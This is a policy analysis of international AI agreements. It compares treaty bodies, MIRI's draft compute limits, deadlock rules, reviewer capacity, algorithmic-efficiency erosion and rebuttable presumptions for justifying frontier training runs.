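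An AI agreement would already apply part of these tests if it had a fixed list of questions that only new evidence could reopen. It could also require objectors to file legible evidence at the start, and give the state whose training is under review a fixed time to reply.

Such rules should not exclude a question just because the state asking it has bad motives. Ghana and Kenya, which abstained, had shown interest in an independent investigation, and China said that Russia's questions had not been answered. The UN's disarmament office had repeatedly said it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but it had no mandate or resources to investigate, so it could not give an independent answer to the states that wanted one. Russia dismissed the office's statements because they relied on Ukraine's own declarations, which the office could not verify.

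An independent finding probably would not have changed Russia's position, but it would have given undecided states something better to rely on than two sets of claims. There was no such finding, and in August 2023 Russia argued that its questions were still open and that it could restart the procedure as often as it liked.

### Inspectors report, governments decide

The IAEA has the technical staff that the biological treaty lacks, and it separates their work from the political decision. Its inspectors take measurements, and its analysts draw conclusions from them. The agency's head reports their conclusions to a board of 35 member states, which decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer it to the Security Council. The board usually decides by consensus, but it can vote when members disagree, and no member has a veto.

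In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work for many years. European governments were negotiating with Iran, and the board did not formally find it in non-compliance until September 2005, by a vote of 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. Venezuela's vote against it would have blocked the finding under the consensus rule used in Geneva.

The separation put the facts on record while governments argued about what to do, though it did not make the board quick or impartial. Under an AI agreement, a secretariat could similarly report that the assistant's chip-hours add up, that a sample of the training matches the declared code, and that one contract is missing. A board of states would then decide whether the justification was good enough.

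Judgments about purpose would still be disputed. The 2003 report on Iran also said there was no evidence so far that the hidden work was part of a weapons programme, and American officials publicly rejected this. The inspectors could measure uranium and date equipment, but their view of the work's purpose carried much less weight. A secretariat that reported on the purpose of a training run would face the same problem more often, because it would have less physical evidence.

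Reviewers would also need permission to enter. Governments can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, which lets them keep out suspected spies. In 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A state hiding something in its training code could likewise reject the reviewers most likely to find it.

### Two inspectors who must both sign

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement relies less on neutral staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Coalition Technical Body under an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The two countries would jointly appoint the body's director-general, and each could veto its decisions.

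The assistant would be far too large for this agreement to allow. But for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft requires something close to a justification. The developer's government must report the run in advance and give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site must then both approve the run in writing.

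Each inspector would have a reason to look for what the other might overlook, though neither would be independent. If both signed, neither government could easily complain later that nobody had checked. They would also have the fairly narrow task of checking whether the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which an expert can do without knowing what the developer wants the model for.

However, an inspector may also withhold approval or demand changes, and the article on training does not list the permitted grounds. The United States and China could therefore each block any country's medium-sized runs, including each other's, for any reason. A French university would need approval from both countries for a run above 10²² FLOP, and France would not initially have a seat on the council. The university would also have to show its code to employees of two foreign governments. Scher and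 colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information.

Deadlock has different effects in different parts of the draft. If one inspector refuses to sign, the run cannot start. If the director-general urgently lowers a compute threshold because of a new danger, the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, but read literally, the draft would let either country veto the pause, even of its own run.

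### Certifying the regulator

An international body could judge how countries regulate AI instead of judging individual training runs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or AI projects. It would check whether a country's laws and regulator meet international standards, and the regulator would then judge that country's developers. Other states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

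Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits a country's aviation authority, and the authority licenses the airlines. Belfield wants an AI agency to play a comparable role, with access to advanced chips as the reward.

This solves several problems in the table. The company's training plan stays with its own government, the international staff can spend months on an audit without delaying a run, and a small team can cover many countries. The auditors could read the regulator's old files to see whether it had ever refused a run or sent one back for more evidence.

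But a competent regulator can still favour its own country's companies. A government could also regulate commercial models well and exempt its intelligence service. Trager and his co-authors propose certification only for civilian AI, so it would not cover the military project that the rival suspects. In the assistant's case, certification would give the rival some assurance about accidents but very little about the project's purpose.

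Withdrawing a certificate also penalizes a country's whole AI industry, so an international body might hesitate to do this to the United States or China over one badly judged run. It would need smaller penalties, such as a period in which foreign reviewers had to countersign every approval.

### When nobody decides

Any of these judges may fail to decide because its members disagree or it runs out of time. The agreement has to specify what happens then.

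If the board must be unanimous to stop a run, and a deadlock lets the run go ahead, a state needs only one reliable ally to protect its run. Suppose the board has 35 member states, the training state cannot vote, and each of the other 34 independently has a 90% chance of voting to stop a dangerous run. The chance that all 34 vote to stop it is 0.9³⁴, or about 3%, so the run would almost always go ahead even though the training state formally has the burden of proof.

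If deadlock prohibits the run, a single objector can stop it. Suppose each member of an approving body has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless run. The run then has about a 90% chance of approval with two members, 46% with 15, and 17% with 35. These figures are only a rough guide, because in reality allies would vote together and a determined rival would always refuse.

Majority voting makes both kinds of deadlock much less likely, but great powers rarely let a majority of other countries decide on their most valuable projects. Negotiators have sometimes compromised by setting a default that only a large majority can overturn. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state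 takes part in that decision.

The World Trade Organization changed its default in a similar way. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the panel's report, because members had to adopt it by consensus. Since then, members have adopted reports automatically unless they all agree to reject them. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear an appeal. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. An AI agreement would need a way to fill vacancies even if one government objected.

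A drafter could combine these ideas and let the secretariat's report set the default. If the staff found the developer's file adequate, the run could start unless a majority of the board voted against it. If they found a specific gap, the run would wait until the developer filled it or a majority approved the run anyway. If the board deadlocked, the technical finding would stand. This would make the secretariat very powerful, so governments would fight over its leadership.

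The agreement needs a rule for when the secretariat does not respond to a justification. If an unanswered justification is approved automatically after thirty days, an overworked secretariat will let weak ones through, and a state could exploit this by filing many at once. If it is refused instead, a government could stop its rivals' training by underfunding the secretariat. A reasonable compromise would allow one extension, after which the secretariat would have to name the evidence it still lacked or let the training run start.

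### Few reviewers and fast runs

Reviewers need to know what a normal frontier training run looks like before they can notice an odd one. Most people with that experience work for the companies that would file the justifications. Others have left but still own shares in a former employer, or hope to return to the industry.

Belfield suggests that independent assessors or third-party auditors could do some of the work. But if a company chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. The agreement could have the secretariat choose the auditor and charge the company. It could also require reviewers to sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining a developer. Both rules would make reviewers more independent, but also more expensive and harder to find.

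The number of reviewers needed depends on what counts as a run. Belfield wrote in 2024 that governance could focus on five to ten companies, and that frontier runs took place only once or twice a year. If that rate applied to each company, there would be at most about 20 justifications to review a year. If each took ten reviewers one month, fewer than 20 people working full time could review them all.

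Scher and colleagues use a much broader definition, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for better settings. If each of ten companies filed 50 such runs a year, the same level of review would take more than 400 people. A threshold of 10²² FLOP would also cover many smaller developers, since 16 H100s can reach it in about a week.

Governments would probably also want their own experts to check the reviewers' work, and these experts would come from the same small group. A country without a frontier developer might have hardly any such experts. It could vote on a justification, but would have to rely on the secretariat or an ally to explain it.

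The pace of training makes judging a justification harder. Russia's 2022 complaint took 126 days from the request for a meeting to the Security Council's vote. Grok 4's training would have taken a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips. A judge that took 126 days would decide after such a run had finished, unless training had to wait for the decision.

Reviewers could save time by following a developer's plans throughout the year, as evaluators embedded in the company would. They would then know most of the justification before the developer submitted it. But after a year of working alongside the same engineers, reviewers might find it harder to reject their request.

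## Would a limit on computing power work without asking for reasons?

A compute limit forbids training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be too large, so the country training the assistant would not have to explain the run, and its rival would not have to judge an explanation. But a limit also blocks harmless runs, misses some dangerous small ones, and weakens each year as developers learn to train better models with less computation.

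### MIRI's limits

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report a run and submit its code beforehand, and the agreement's technical body oversees the run. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission and report nothing.

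These limits are far below current practice. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 500 times as much computing power as the main limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that much smaller models also exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP.

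Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they propose limiting compute instead. They expect models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP using mid-2025 algorithms to be safe. They chose a low limit because they want to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades. A government with more modest aims could set a higher one.

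### What a limit avoids

Under the draft, if a run breaks the limits without authorisation, the other parties assume that it aims at superintelligence, so a state cannot defend it by saying it was meant for hospitals. An accuser only has to prove the size of the run, which is much easier than proving a forbidden purpose.

A number also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "peaceful purposes". Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty's history is less reassuring than they suggest, because each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, which depend on the local rock. In the 1980s the US government repeatedly said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after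 the two countries had agreed on better measurements.

An AI limit would depend on compute accounting in the same way. Inspectors could probably notice a second assistant, but would have much more trouble finding a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP among a million chips.

A limit on computing power that doesn't ask for reasons must still place the burden of proof on someone. In the online version of MIRI's draft, Article VII requires operators to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that nobody is using them for prohibited training. Insufficient evidence therefore counts against the state, as it would under a duty to justify training. However, the state has to show what its chips did, which is usually easier than showing why it ran them.

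### Harmless large runs and dangerous small ones

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover some models that hardly anyone fears. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of narrow models trained with exactly that much compute for tasks such as forecasting the weather, transcribing speech or playing chess. The Commission does not count them as general-purpose models because they can do only a few things well. MIRI's draft would forbid slightly larger versions unless the developer obtained an exception. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP the most cautious option but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens.

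Some small models may be dangerous because of what they learn. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump later revoked, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A treaty could vary its limits in the same way. Inspectors would then have to check what kind of data each training run used, so developers would have to reveal more than the amount of computing power.

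A limit would also do little to address the rival's original suspicion. An intelligence service could take an existing model and train it to break into power grids. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 10²² FLOP, the service could train a model of 100 billion weights on about 17 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 books. That is probably far more text than it would need, and MIRI's draft would not require it to report the run.

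Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models trained above it, although many current techniques stop helping after a point. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds impose no obligations on this kind of use. It treats thresholds as useful for initially screening for potentially capable models, but not for governing those models after training.

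MIRI argues that a limit should stop dangerous models from being created. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Very heavy use might still need a large data centre, which inspectors would already be watching. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft, would let people keep using existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. That has become harder to assume since OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. If he is wrong about even one existing model, inspectors would have to monitor its use, possibly on small groups of chips, as well as new training.

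### How fast a fixed limit weakens

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a developer can do as much with 10²⁴ FLOP as with 27 times that amount today (3³). If the yearly gain is sixfold, the multiple is 216 (6³). Researchers call computation adjusted for these gains effective compute.

| Yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years, in today's terms | Time until a permitted run matches the assistant |
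|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | Never |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 years |
| 50 times | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 years |

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate of about 3 times a year, while Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 6 times, with a range from no gain to 50 times.

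Ho and colleagues first combine the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then separate the part of each year's improvement that comes from larger runs from the part that comes from better algorithms and data. If Δb is the yearly improvement in the score at constant compute, and k measures how much the score rises with extra compute, the yearly saving in compute is

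exp(Δb / k).

With their central values of 0.297 and 0.168, this comes to about 5.9. The result is very sensitive to k, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models. The estimated yearly gain is about 4 times using the Llama 2 models and about 20 times using the Llama 3.1 models, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ so much.

The gain may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Many other improvements gave small savings that did not grow with scale.

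If future breakthroughs resemble the transformer, a limit might last longer than the headline rates suggest, because developers could not train at the scale where new methods help most. But the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million weights. A developer can train far larger ones with 10²⁴ FLOP, and might therefore still get much of the benefit under the limit. Developers who could no longer build larger models would also put more effort into efficiency.

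A treaty could respond by lowering the limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP within three years to keep the most capable permitted model at the same level. If it became six times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any report. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller groups of chips, because the draft lets groups of up to 16 H100s go unmonitored, and after three years of threefold gains a single H100 would be as useful for training as 27 are today.

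MIRI would therefore also restrict research into more capable AI and have inspectors interview researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial, but think the restrictions could be fairly narrow. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments would again have to consider purpose when deciding which research to forbid, because a more efficient training method helps a hospital's model and a weapon equally. The restrictions would also be much less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

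### Exceptions to the limit

MIRI's draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company training the assistant might describe it as medical technology. Officials would then have to ask who will use it, what else it can do and whether the hospitals are real customers, even though a limit was supposed to make these questions unnecessary.

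Two versions of the draft give different bodies the power to grant exceptions. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, the technical body grants them, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The online version, *Article IV*, requires a two-thirds majority of the agreement's executive council. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the online version does not require the two inspectors' signatures. A run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend this period repeatedly.

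### Three ways to combine limits and reasons

Since some reasons are hard to avoid, a drafter could require them only for certain runs, by setting a limit with justified exemptions. Most states would only have to show that they had stayed below the limit. A state that wanted a larger run would apply for permission and carry the burden of proof. This would reduce the number of justifications states file and let them keep their secrets by not applying. But every country with a frontier developer would probably apply. If the United States and China each had a veto, they might also trade approvals, so that each got its most valuable run and neither examined the other's closely.

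Another option is to require a justification only when another party raises a specific doubt. States would report large runs in advance and could then start them. For the assistant, the company would give inspectors cryptographic commitments to its training plan, data and contracts, but keep the documents. If the rival found evidence of a contract with a military cyber unit, the government would have to disclose the relevant documents and respond. The commitments would prevent it from substituting more convenient documents after the challenge.

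A challenge rule protects most secrets and does not require a state to rule out every possible misuse. It works less well against a closed state, where a rival is less likely to find anything specific. States may also be reluctant to use it, as they have been with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agreement could also let inspectors open some files at random. If they picked four of 20 reported runs a year, each run would have a 20% chance of selection. If a closed state had a 10% chance of being caught in a lie without random checks, adding them would raise that chance to 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or less if opening the file did not always expose the lie.

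The EU's AI Act takes a third approach, the rebuttable presumption. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 52 requires the European Commission to reject any rebuttal that the developer does not substantiate well enough.

Under the guidelines, a developer contesting this presumption should submit actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, its size and how the developer selected the data. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to place a model outside the rule. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the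 information it submitted turns out to have been misleading, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

A treaty could prohibit any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP unless the state shows that the model will not be among the most capable. Unlike with an exemption, reviewers would have to accept evidence that met the standard, even if they disliked the project. This rule would suit weather models well, because an inspector could see that the training data consisted of temperatures and air pressures and that the model could not produce text.

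It would not help the assistant, which is meant to be good at many things. Under the European approach, neither a harmless purpose nor a good control argument would rebut the presumption. A treaty intended to allow well-guarded general models would therefore need exemptions as well.

| Rule | Proving a negative | Exposing secrets | Rewarding false declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain limit | The state must show that it trained nothing above the limit, but not what it intends | Inspectors learn where the chips are and how the state uses them | A lie about size may work; a lie about purpose gains nothing |
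| Limit with exemptions | Only applicants must address intentions or misuse | Applicants reveal their plans | A state can obtain a large run by inventing a purpose |
| Justification after a challenge | The state answers one specific doubt | Most files stay closed | Closed states attract fewer well-founded challenges, though random checks help |
| Rebuttable presumption | Manageable for narrow models, very hard for general ones | Reviewers see the design, data and forecasts, but need not see customers | A state might disguise a general model as a narrow one, but tests could expose it |

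### Who must show that the limit can be lifted

A state that has never had to justify a training run may still have to justify ending the limit. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest possible conditions for lifting them, including years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Someone would have to argue that the world had met these conditions, which would amount to a safety justification for AI development as a whole.

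Under the draft agreement, the executive council acts by consensus, so a state that wants a higher limit has to persuade both the United States and China. Either could refuse for its own reasons, such as protecting the lead its existing models gave it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends nearly the opposite default. A new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on them by then, the agreement would end unless they extended it by two years. States that wanted to keep the limit would have to persuade the others. This default gives governments less reason to fear a permanent ban, but a state that wants the limit to end could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire.

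A fixed limit might not restrain much after five years. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then be equivalent to one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, nearly half the compute used to train the assistant. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the run would be equivalent to about fifteen times the assistant's training compute. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restricting research for the decision to matter.

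The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about danger. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but this does not show that AI has become safer. A lack of serious incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because it concerns the models in use and not the stronger ones that a higher limit would allow. A state that wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

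Evidence of progress in safety would be more relevant but harder to interpret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system's developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that relied on the first result might have raised the limit too early.

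The agreement proposed in the same paper would also let a member withdraw with four months' notice after "extraordinary events", such as a country outside the agreement building a large data centre. The member would have to give reasons, but the other parties might not accept them. North Korea gave its reasons for leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many members did not recognise its withdrawal, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later.
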